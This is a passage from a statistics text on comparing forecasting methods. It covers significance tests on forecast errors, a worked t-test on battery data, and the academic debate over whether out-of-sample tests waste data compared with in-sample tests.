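With so many errors, almost any difference is significant. Reporting the gap in ranks required for significance does not solve this problem, because the gap shrinks as the sample grows, as Islam and Mohammed's own figures of 0.37 and 0.92 show. They recommend reporting it because they say it does not inflate with the number of series. The size of the improvement is more useful. The best method, a neural network called DeepAR, had an average scaled error 26% lower than the baseline's.

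Which forecaster looks better can also depend on the error measure. LightGBM had a lower average scaled error than the baseline, but it was significantly worse in the significance test, which used absolute errors.

For batteries, a tester can avoid most of these problems by treating each battery as one observation. Suppose the average loss differences between the two lines on eight batteries are 1.8, 0.9, −0.3, 2.2, 0.4, 1.1, −0.6 and 1.3 points. Their mean is 0.85 and their standard deviation is 0.97, so the *t* statistic is

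$$\frac{0.85}{0.97/\sqrt{8}} \approx 2.5$$

The limit for eight observations is 2.36, so the three-reading line is significantly better, though only just. Each battery counts as one observation however many cutoffs it has, so overlapping forecasts can't make the evidence look stronger than it is. The calculation still assumes the batteries are independent, which would be doubtful if they had all aged in the same test chamber.

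### Does holding out data waste it?

Some econometricians object to any use of out-of-sample tests to compare models. Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, says that the Diebold-Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts and that much of the later literature misuses it to compare models. A researcher can test whether a predictor belongs in a model by fitting the model to the whole sample and testing the predictor's coefficient. This in-sample test uses every observation for both estimation and testing.

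Inoue and Kilian (2005) had made a similar case in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*. Researchers often find that a variable predicts well in-sample but not out-of-sample, and conclude that the in-sample result was a fluke. Inoue and Kilian think the out-of-sample test more likely missed a real effect, because splitting the sample loses information. They also deny that out-of-sample tests protect against searching for a lucky result. A researcher who sees a disappointing result can try another predictor and run the test again, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper (Inoue and Kilian, 2002).

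Hansen and Timmermann (2015) later made the loss of power precise in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*. They proved that, in large samples, common out-of-sample statistics are equivalent to ordinary tests of the coefficients. For nested linear models with an expanding window, the out-of-sample statistic amounts to the full-sample evidence for the extra predictor minus the evidence in the first training window, plus a constant. Diebold concludes that all the statistic's power comes from the data after the split, so it has less power than a test on the whole sample.

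Their formula also shows the handicap of the larger model. If the first training window is a share ρ of the data and the one extra predictor is worthless, the statistic behaves like

$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,(Z_1^2-Z_2^2)+\log\rho$$

where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are independent standard normal variables. The first part averages zero, so the mean is log ρ, which is always negative. With half the data in the first window, it is −0.69.

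Hansen and Timmermann argue in their reply to Diebold that this handicap is useful. They simulated a search for the best four-predictor model when none of the predictors had value. In-sample, a single model had a 5% chance of beating the benchmark by a set margin. Out-of-sample, a researcher had to try all 4,845 combinations of four predictors from a pool of 20 to have the same chance. A complex model that wins out-of-sample is therefore less likely than one that wins in-sample to have won because the researcher tried many models.

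The apparent contradiction with Inoue and Kilian comes from the use of different critical values. Inoue and Kilian adjust each test's critical values so that both tests have the same rate of false findings, and the out-of-sample test then loses its advantage. Hansen and Timmermann keep the standard critical values, which are very strict for large models. They acknowledge that the protection weakens if the tester compensates for a large model's complexity. The strict values also make it harder for a large model with real predictive value to win.

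Clark and McCracken think the best reason for out-of-sample tests is that relationships change. A predictor that worked for 30 years and then stopped can still look significant over the whole sample. An out-of-sample test makes its forecasts in sequence, so it can detect a change that the model doesn't allow for. Hansen and Timmermann also value these tests because they show when a method works and when it fails.

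The objection is also weaker when the goal is to forecast well. Inoue and Kilian themselves distinguish testing for a real relationship from choosing a forecasting model, because a model that leaves out a real effect can forecast better. And when the forecasts come from experts or from a company that keeps its method secret, there may be no model to refit to the full sample.

Choosing a model by its out-of-sample errors can be inefficient, even when forecasting is the only goal. Diebold (2017) describes work in which Hirano and Wright trace the source of this inefficiency and find that bagging can greatly reduce it. Bagging repeats the model selection on many random resamples of the data and averages the resulting forecasts, so the final forecast depends less on which model had the smallest errors in one sample.
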